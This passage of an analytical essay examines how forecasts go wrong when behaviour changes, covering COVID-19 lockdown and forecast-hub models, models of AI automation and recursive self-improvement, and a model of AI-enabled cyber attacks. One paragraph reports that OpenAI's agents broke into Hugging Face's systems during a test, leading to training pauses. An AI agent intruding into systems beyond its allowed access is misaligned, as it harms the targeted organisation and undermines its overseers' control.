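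Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports that England had recorded 45,130 deaths by 1 June. The gap between this figure and the model's 510,000 is due to legal restrictions, what people would have done without them, and any errors in the model. The first two effects can't be separated because nobody observed how many people would have died without a lockdown. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model was absurd, as some people have claimed, or show how many lives lockdown saved, as others have.

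The basic scenario also overstates the effect of policy, because it assumes that nobody reacts to the epidemic. Suppose frightened people would have stayed at home anyway and held British deaths to 200,000. A policy that reduced deaths to 50,000 would then have saved 150,000 lives, not the 460,000 implied by the basic scenario. A government that measures its options against that scenario makes the mistake Lucas described, because it holds fixed a decision rule that would have changed.

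Economists and statisticians can simulate the outcome that didn't happen, but they need a second model. In the study of lockdown timing, the simulation with the actual lockdown date produced 46,393 deaths, very close to the real total. The simulation with a lockdown one week earlier produced about 12,000. The close match to the real total supports the model's account of what happened in England. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened under the earlier lockdown, when people would have been ordered to stay at home before they had seen as many deaths.

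The dispute was still going in 2025, when Johnson discussed Britain's lockdown of early 2021 in an exchange with Simon Wood and colleagues (*Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of `Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, 2025). Daily deaths peaked at 1,328 on 19 January and then fell by about 28 per cent a week, for a total of 33,773 over the next hundred days. Johnson argues that even if infections would have fallen without a lockdown, they might have fallen more slowly, and a decline of 10 per cent a week would have meant 65,100 deaths. The 10 per cent is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that the lockdown could have saved many lives even if infections would have fallen without it.

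Parts of a projection like Report 9 can still be checked. Later antibody surveys show how many people had caught the virus and what share of them died. Modellers can also rerun the original program with the measures governments actually took, on the dates they took them, and compare the result with what happened. That would test how the model represents those measures, but it couldn't show how people behave when a government does nothing.

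### Scored forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Short-term forecasts are easier to judge. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week before the outcome was known. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. The organisers asked for unconditional forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behaviour might change, but most teams assumed a particular future.

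The evaluations use a baseline that repeats the latest week's figure for each of the next four weeks, with a range based on past changes. They score ranges as well as central forecasts. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time, the score is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. A range of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if 150 people die but 600 if 250 do. A wider range of 50 to 300 scores 250 in either case. Narrow ranges therefore score well in quiet weeks and very badly in a surge. The weighted interval score averages such scores over several ranges.

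*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. Eighteen beat the baseline. The best was the Hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts and had 39 per cent less error than the baseline. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead in every state, the error was three to four times the one-week figure. Most of that increase came from underestimating how far deaths could rise.

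Forecasts of cases were worse than forecasts of deaths. Forecasters can use recent cases to predict deaths, because infected people test positive before they die, but they have no similarly reliable early signal for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven models beat the baseline for the states. Most models scored best in weeks when a state's cases were low or at a peak, and worst when they were rising or falling. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

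Peaks were hard to predict, even though the models' scores at peaks look respectable. The models predicted a further rise more often for peak weeks than for weeks in which cases were rising. Cramer and colleagues found a matching pattern for deaths in several state waves, with forecasts too low as deaths rose and too high as they fell. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained fewer than 80 per cent of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95 per cent, but only because they were very wide.

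Cramer and colleagues warn against ranking models only by their performance at turning points, because this rewards anyone who constantly predicts dramatic change. A forecaster who predicted a reversal every week for 79 weeks would have caught every turning point and been wrong in nearly all the other weeks.

Changing behaviour is one plausible reason for these errors, along with new variants and reporting delays. Only three of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period, and only one of those three beat the baseline both for the states and for the country. Three models are too few to show whether the assumption helps, since the models differed in many other ways.

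### Putting behaviour inside the model

*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) is a more controlled comparison of three models that describe the disease in the same way and differ only in how they represent people's responses to it. It fits each model to weekly deaths during the first wave in nine places, including Bogotá, Jakarta, London and New York.

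- The mobility model uses data from Google on how much people moved about. If movement falls by half, contacts fall to a quarter, because both people in a meeting have to be out.
- The cautious-group model moves susceptible people into a group with a lower risk of infection as reported deaths rise, and lets them drift back later.
- The formula model reduces transmission directly, with a function like 1/(1 + D) that also counts all deaths so far.

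The mobility model treats movement as an exogenous variable, so forecasting with it requires values for future movement. Gozzi and colleagues assumed that movement would stay at its latest value. The other two models generate the behavioural response internally.

| | Mobility | Cautious group | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where it had the smallest average error in the fit | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Places where it did best after a penalty for extra parameters | 5 | 4 | 0 |
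| Median forecast error over four weeks (baseline = 1) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Share of forecasts better than the baseline | 60% | almost 70% | 58% |

The second row uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each parameter. With 20 weeks of data, adding a parameter that doesn't improve the fit divides a model's relative probability by about 4.5. In Gauteng, South Africa, the cautious-group model had an average error of 25 per cent of weekly deaths, against 32 per cent for the mobility model, but after the penalty the mobility model had a 94 per cent probability of being the better one. The penalty on the mobility model may be too small, because its daily contact figures come from Google and don't count as parameters, although they carry a great deal of information.

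Mobility data could also be misleading. In March 2020, people in Bogotá and Gauteng moved about less because of worldwide alarm, before their own epidemics had grown much, so the mobility model put the turning point far too early.

The models that include a behavioural response forecast slightly better than the mobility model, though their lead varied by place. Gozzi and colleagues used figures that health agencies had since corrected, whereas Forecast Hub teams had only the figures available each week. Averaging the three models usually gave better forecasts than any one of them.

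All three models include some change in behaviour, so the contest doesn't measure how much is lost by leaving it out. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, tested this by fitting one model with constant transmission and three with a response to deaths in 30 US locations. They conclude that the constant model misestimates both how easily the virus spreads and how many people it will infect. In the plateau example, a constant model may fit the levelling-off in deaths with an R₀ of 1.5 when the true value is 2.5. It would then predict that 58 per cent of people will eventually catch the disease, although caution is holding infections to about 5 per cent a year.

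A good fit doesn't show how strongly people changed their behaviour. For Santiago de Chile, the mobility and cautious-group models fitted deaths about equally well, but the mobility model put R₀ at 4.2 and the other two models put it below 1.9. A high R₀ with a strong response can produce a similar curve to a low R₀ with a weak one, but the two imply very different outcomes when people stop being careful. None of the three models separates what people chose to do from what governments ordered, so none can forecast the effect of lifting a lockdown.

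Estimating how people respond to an epidemic takes more than accurate data on the disease. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, simulated epidemics in which they knew the true response. Even with complete data on the disease and a model of the correct form, their estimates of the response were systematically wrong when the data covered only the first wave. In the simulations, people reacted after a delay about as long as the wave, so most of the evidence about their reaction arrived after the wave had ended.

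Experience of earlier waves can help forecasters. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared forecasts made in early 2021 and found that two detailed simulations anticipated a downturn in Polish cases, which it calls a rather rare exception. The teams behind both simulations had drawn heavily on how earlier restrictions had worked in Poland.

But the response estimated from earlier waves may itself change, as people tire of caution or come to fear the disease less. Suppose that one daily death per million is enough to halve contacts in the first wave, but that it takes four in the second. The plateau then rises from 1.5 daily deaths per million to 6. A model that included a perfect measurement of the first response would forecast only a quarter of the deaths that occurred.

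## Models of AI progress and risk, and what they assume will stay constant

Epidemic forecasters could study earlier waves, but people who forecast AI progress have no similar precedent. Their models mainly concern what happens when AI systems take over AI research, and nearly all the data come from years when people did most of that research. To forecast beyond that change, a modeller has to assume that some relationships from those years will still hold.

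### Three models of automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, set the pattern for later models. It starts from effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks in the economy and in AI research. Automated research then improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute again.

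The timing depends largely on assumptions about how much effective compute it would take to automate every task and how much less it would take to automate the first 20 per cent. Davidson called this difference the FLOP gap (a FLOP is a floating-point operation, a unit of computing work). With his preferred settings, the model predicted human-level AI in about 2040. With more recent figures for chips and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

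Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), from a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts the same chain inside a model of the world economy. Between the starting threshold and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

where f₀ is the share at the start and C is effective compute. Suppose that AI can do 10 per cent of tasks, that full automation takes 10³⁶ operations, and that the gap is four powers of ten. Nothing happens until C reaches 10³², and at 10³⁴ the share is 55 per cent. If the gap is eight powers of ten, automation starts at 10²⁸ and has reached 78 per cent by 10³⁴.

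In GATE, AI systems work alongside people. The model treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over the whole future. GATE measures research effort by spending, so AI speeds up research by making the world richer, without doing any of the research itself.

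The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, starts from the trend in AI systems' time horizons, the length of programming task they can complete, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It includes an estimate of the time horizon a system would need to be an "Automated Coder", able to replace a project's entire coding staff. The model represents research effort as the number of experiments a laboratory can run, which depends on coding labour and computing power, and how well it chooses them. The developers call this skill "research taste", and in the model it also improves as AI does.

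| | Davidson's model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Compute for full automation, FLOP gap, growth in spending | The same two thresholds, returns to research, cost of expanding quickly | METR's trend, growth in computing power and staff, AI's research taste |
| State variables (carried from one period to the next) | Stock of chips, efficiency of hardware and software | The same, plus labour, capital and the largest training run | Computing power, software efficiency, and AI's skill at coding and research |
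| Outputs | Dates of 20 and 100 per cent automation | World output, consumption, investment, share of tasks automated | Dates of an Automated Coder, of AI that surpasses the best researchers, and of superintelligence |
| Held constant | Both thresholds, returns to research | Both thresholds, the list of tasks, how easily one task replaces another, productivity outside AI | How skill rises with effective compute, returns to research, how far scarce computing power limits experiments |

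With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data. His forecast gives a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085. The model's dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than those from the group's previous model. The developers attribute more of that change to how they now model automated research than to new evidence about AI. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* of April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

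### The equation the models share

All three models contain some version of this equation for the growth rate of software efficiency A:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A rises as less computing power is needed to reach a given result, and R is research effort. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when effort rises, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. The equation comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

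While people do the research, R grows because laboratories hire staff and buy chips. If A grows at a steady rate, the two effects must balance, so that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Progress therefore keeps a steady pace only while research effort keeps growing. If effort stays the same, software still improves, but more and more slowly. Full automation could change this. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A varies as

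A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even with no additional chips, and when λ is smaller, each takes longer. The table shows how many months each doubling takes when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
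| 5 | 3 | 12 | 48 |

With β at 0.5, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. Real software would reach some limit first. GATE allows for this by multiplying the growth rate by a factor that falls to zero as efficiency approaches a maximum the user sets.

Comparing λ with β can show whether progress will speed up after automation, but only if R then rises in proportion to A. Under that assumption, progress speeds up if λ exceeds β. The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past data by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

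### What data from human research leave open

Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. In recent years both have grown at similar rates, perhaps threefold a year. When both triple, research effort triples too, however easily one can replace the other. Now suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the stock of chips stays the same.

| How easily labour replaces computing power | Both inputs triple | Labour × 100, same chips |
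|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | × 3 | × 50.5 |
| Fairly easily (elasticity of substitution 1) | × 3 | × 10 |
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | × 3 | × 2 |
| Not at all | × 3 | × 1 |

The middle column is the same in every row, so data from those years can't show which row is right. The two-equation model of national income had the same problem when income barely changed from year to year. In 2025, two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had tried to avoid this problem by using changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

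Past data are also a poor guide to how well AI replaces people, since AI may be good at some parts of the work and poor at others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a system, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress of this kind to produce growth spurts, in which research speeds up for a while and then stalls.

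They cite one experiment that points this way, in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found gains cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, ran into diminishing returns much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

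The estimates of software progress have a similar weakness. Researchers usually infer A from the improvement in AI that growth in computing power doesn't explain, and for years computing power for training grew four- or fivefold annually. Work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors in 2025 indicates that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping beyond a certain point unless the training runs also grow. In that case, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gain far less from automated research than the historical trend implies.

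### How strong the feedback is now

Between no automation and full automation, suppose that a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises research effort by q per cent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

q × (λ/β) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate q using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling effective compute adds about 7 points to the score. If λ/β is 1, those 7 points would also have to triple research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

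They then make a rough comparison with experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. In the spring of 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. On these figures q is about 0.56, and the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

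This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The estimate is for Claude Mythos Preview, but the score they use is for a different model. It also measures only the productivity of labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of the effort and the rest doesn't change, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises the total by 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point.

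Other assumptions make the feedback look stronger. By one estimate, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. λ/β would then be about 2.1 and the threshold 7 per cent a point, below the reported 9. Any recent increase would also be obscured in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average for those points would be twice as high and above even the original threshold.

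There are signs of such an increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models from 2025. But if laboratories are now expanding their research effort this quickly, λ/β may be lower than the older growth rates suggest. The method also relies on steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to continue if the feedback takes off.

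In another loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data. The strengths of the loops add up in their extended model, so if the software loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops must contribute 0.44 to bring the total to 1. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly. An acceleration in software might also stay narrow. AI could rapidly get better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while its effect on the rest of the economy grows much more slowly.

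### A model of AI-enabled cyber attacks

Models of risk start from a given level of AI capability and estimate how much harm people could do with it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for the research group SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one, the expected damage in a year is

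number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The modellers used past incidents to estimate a baseline without useful AI. They then asked how each number in it would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks of hacking skill. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts answered for all nine scenarios.

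For seven of the nine scenarios, the answers implied that the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage. For the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they implied that it lowered the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

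The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens when each side adapts. A successful attack costs the victim $1 million.

| | No AI | Attackers use AI | Defenders respond | Attackers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Running hostile code | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaining wider permissions | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
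| Reaching other machines | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doing damage worth a ransom | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Chance that all five succeed | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Expected damage | $10m | $58m | $7m | $15m |

In the third column, defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, which makes it harder for attackers to get in. They also detect intruders sooner and keep better backups, so locking a company's files does less harm. The attackers then stop locking files and instead threaten to publish them, which backups can't prevent. Murray and colleagues similarly report that the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to lock and steal files, now increasingly only steals them.

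Fewer people would also attempt attacks if they paid less, and a police campaign could reduce the number further. The fixed link from benchmark scores to risk resembles the second column, and the modellers say that successful attacks will increase "in the absence of improvement to defenses". They also warn that these models will need constant revision because attackers, defenders and police keep reacting to one another.

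### Changed decisions and new technology

Lucas's objection applies directly to the cyber models, because an attacker's chance of getting into a network depends on how much its owner spends on security, and the owner will spend more when attacks increase. It applies to models of AI investment for the same reason. A model that extends past growth in chip spending assumes that investors will keep responding to AI as they have so far.

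GATE handles this better than the other two models. Its planner recalculates the best investment whenever the user changes an assumption, much as a household in a DSGE model does when the policy rule changes. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how automation will proceed. In an optional version, the planner considers several paths that look identical at first, some of which level off before AI can do everything. But the true path always leads to full automation, so investors in the model can be cautious about a plateau, but one never occurs. Because it has a single planner, GATE also leaves out competition, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't show a company holding back a system, or releasing it early, in response to rivals.

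Other constants in these models don't depend on anyone's decisions. The computing power needed to automate a task, for example, is a technical fact that people's expectations can't change. If progress slows because useful training data runs out, or speeds up because of a new kind of algorithm, the old equations fail even though no one has revised a decision rule, so modelling expectations better would not help.

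Some parameters that seem technical depend on people's decisions. Algorithms may have worked best at large scale because researchers expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories with a fixed supply of chips might start to find algorithms that use them better. A forecaster who assumed the old pattern would continue would then be too pessimistic, for the reason Lucas gave.

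The choices of laboratories and governments are harder still to model. The AI Futures forecasts assume that progress runs as fast as technically feasible, but in 2026 the leading laboratories sometimes chose to go slower. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it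 was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that the condition can fail, but they do not refute the AI Futures forecasts, just as the decline of Ebola in Liberia did not refute a projection that assumed no new interventions. The pauses were short, and a two-week delay hardly matters to a forecast for 2030. Regular pauses would matter much more. If every doubling of efficiency in the fastest column of the earlier table led to an incident and a three-month pause, the doublings would take 15, 11.5, 9, 7.2 and 6 months, and none could take less than three. Progress would still speed up, but infinitely many doublings would no longer fit into 41 months.

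A few episodes in one year aren't enough to estimate how laboratories will respond to the next incident. Most of the pauses covered only some of a company's work, and a company that fears losing its lead may decide not to pause at all. Governments could speed up AI progress by subsidising chips or slow it by restricting training. Local opposition is already having some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

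### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The forecasts can also influence these decisions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that models based on computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work gives investors a reason to buy chips now, which may bring the date forward. It may also lead governments to restrict training, which would push the date back.

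Moore's law is the best-known forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chip makers came to use the trend as a schedule. From the 1990s the industry published road maps that set out what future chips would require and when, so a company making one kind of equipment could invest expecting the other kinds to be ready too. Companies also had reason to keep up with the trend because they could expect their rivals to do so.

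Keeping to the timetable took more and more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips required about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend therefore stayed steady partly because companies were willing to keep increasing their effort. Expectations could not overcome every physical limit, though. Processor speeds had risen along with the number of components but largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat.

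A small example shows how much a forecast could affect the date it predicts. Suppose that full automation of AI research is ten years away if everyone expects it in ten years, and that each year taken off the published forecast attracts enough investment to bring the true date forward by 0.4 years. A mistaken forecast of five years then leads to automation in eight. If early forecasts instead mainly lead to regulation, and each year taken off the forecast delays the true date by 0.4 years, the same forecast leads to automation in twelve.

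In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. A forecaster who knows how people will respond can often find a figure that will still be right after they do. But nobody has measured how strongly investors or governments respond to forecasts of AI. If investors act on a forecast and it comes true, that is weaker evidence for the model than if nobody had read the forecast.

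## Methods for testing models of AI progress and risk

Nobody can yet check a forecast of fully automated AI research against the outcome, so tests have to use other evidence, such as the forecasting model's code, its fit to past data or its predictions for the next year or two. In the RAND report of April 2026, Sarma and colleagues propose five methods. Independent researchers would replicate the influential models, build competing ones and run red-team exercises, in which people try to construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. Researchers would also keep a common record of what each model assumes, and forecasters would compete to predict milestones six to 24 months away.

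Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the report, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. Some drafts cited papers that did not exist or overstated how confident a source was, and the reviewers corrected the errors they found. Readers can judge the report's proposals on their merits, but its claims about the field need more careful checking. One such claim is that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the simulation models' results or find coding errors. That is fair as a claim about systematic efforts, but volunteers had already found serious errors in two of the best-known models.

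### What each method can find

| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Coding errors, code that differs from its description, results that depend on one uncertain number | A false assumption that the replicator copies |
| Competing models | A conclusion that depends on one model's structure | A mistake that all the models share |
| Red-team exercises | Plausible events that the model leaves out | Events nobody thinks of, and how likely any event is |
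| Documented assumptions | The reason two forecasts disagree | Assumptions nobody noticed making, and whether any assumption is true |
| Milestone forecasts | A wrong pace, or ranges that are too narrow | A change that begins after the milestone |

The first model Sarma and colleagues want others to replicate is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, based partly on how much the human brain uses. Estimates for the brain differ by factors of thousands or more, so someone could reproduce every calculation and still learn little about when human-level AI might arrive.

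Comparing competing models can expose a faulty assumption only if the models don't all share it. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all use a version of the same equation for software progress, so if that equation stops holding after automation, all three could be wrong. A red team might have noticed in 2025 that the AI Futures forecasts assumed laboratories would never choose to slow down, but it could not have predicted how often they would pause or for how long.

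Checking milestone forecasts against results has the best record of exposing errors. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores and compared them with the actual scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual score was far above what most forecasters had thought likely. Professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, although machine learning researchers had improved by then. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Comparisons like this can show that a whole group of forecasters underestimates progress, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at predicting next year's scores may not carry over to a vague question about 2040.

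### An assumption hidden in Davidson's code

Davidson published the code of his model, and a critic who read it found an assumption that is easy to overlook. The user enters the effective compute for full automation and the FLOP gap, and the code works out the requirements for the earliest tasks from these two numbers. With g as the seventh root of the FLOP gap,

20 per cent requirement = full requirement / g^7

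5 per cent requirement = full requirement / g^9.5

Suppose a user becomes more pessimistic about only the hardest tasks, so that full automation takes a thousand times more compute than in Davidson's preferred settings, while the requirement for 20 per cent automation stays the same.

| Share of tasks automated | Preferred settings | Hardest tasks need 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
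| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The formula alone makes the easiest tasks about twelve times easier. Investors in the model start spending much more once AI can do 6 per cent of tasks, and AI now reaches that point about two and a half years sooner. A more pessimistic assumption about the last tasks therefore brings the investment boom forward.

The critic rewrote the formula so that each early requirement is a fixed fraction of the 20 per cent requirement, and the odd result disappeared. Replicating a model lets others change one input and see how the output changes, as the critic did here. This check can't show which formula is more accurate, because nobody has measured how much compute it takes to automate 5 per cent of human work.

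The critic also disputes Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower transition from 20 to 100 per cent automation means that full automation arrives earlier. Davidson got this result by widening the FLOP gap and leaving the other parameters alone. But whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate may also make AI a poorer substitute for people in research. When the critic changed both the gap and the substitutability, and also removed the model's option to trade training compute against the compute needed to run the AI, the slower transition went with a later date for full automation. This objection has the same form as Lucas's, that the modeller holds a parameter fixed although the cause of the change would move it too.

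Changing a single setting can also shift the model's dates. Another reviewer argued that doubling the number of researchers adds less to progress than Davidson assumed, and found that reducing this effect in the model moves full automation from 2040 to 2045.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. An earlier model, published with the scenario, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

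In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of that model's equations and code. The forecasters replied late that year in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They rejected most of the criticisms, accepted several and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

Most of the dispute was about the shape of one curve. The model extended METR's time horizons and gave a weight of 45 per cent to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, counting tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

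4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this formula. As titotal pointed out, AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By that reasoning, AI with a horizon of one millisecond is about 20 doublings behind, so its first doubling would take three years and its horizon would become infinite in about 30 years instead of 45 months. This is a good answer to the objection about the starting point, but the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last still has little support, and the date depends heavily on it. With a reduction of 5 per cent, the 45 months become 90, and with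 15 per cent they become 30.

Past data can't settle which growth curve is right. The critique fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. Both fit about equally well, but one reaches infinity before 2030 and the other gives a horizon of only a few months at that date. The forecasters agree that many different lines fit the data, and say they rely mainly on a conceptual argument. An AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so building one would require faster than exponential growth at some point. This is a reasonable argument about the end of the curve, but it does little to show whether the acceleration starts at a horizon of an hour or a year. Lifland's own guesses about how much easier later doublings get implied a reduction of 7 per cent per doubling at short horizons and 30 per cent at long ones.

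The clearest error came to light when titotal ran the model backwards. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code moved between the two in equal proportions, so halfway there the multiplier was

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Run into the past, the same rule gives multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools used to slow research down. Lifland had intended to apply the rule to the gain alone, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. The halfway value is then

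1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

and the multiplier never falls below 1. Fixing this error alone delayed the median date by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, plus a few of the forecasters' own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

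After the repair, the accelerating curve matched METR's past figures much better. The forecasters admit that this was largely luck, since they hadn't checked the model against past figures before publishing it. The match is therefore some evidence for the curve, but they give that evidence little weight because METR's data points are few and noisy.

The critique also found that the model's description did not always match its code. The forecasters had published a graph of rising time horizons that their model did not generate, and a later check found a separate error in the graph's formula. In the more complex version of the model, the forecasters based their guesses partly on a fitted curve for RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation did not use the curve.

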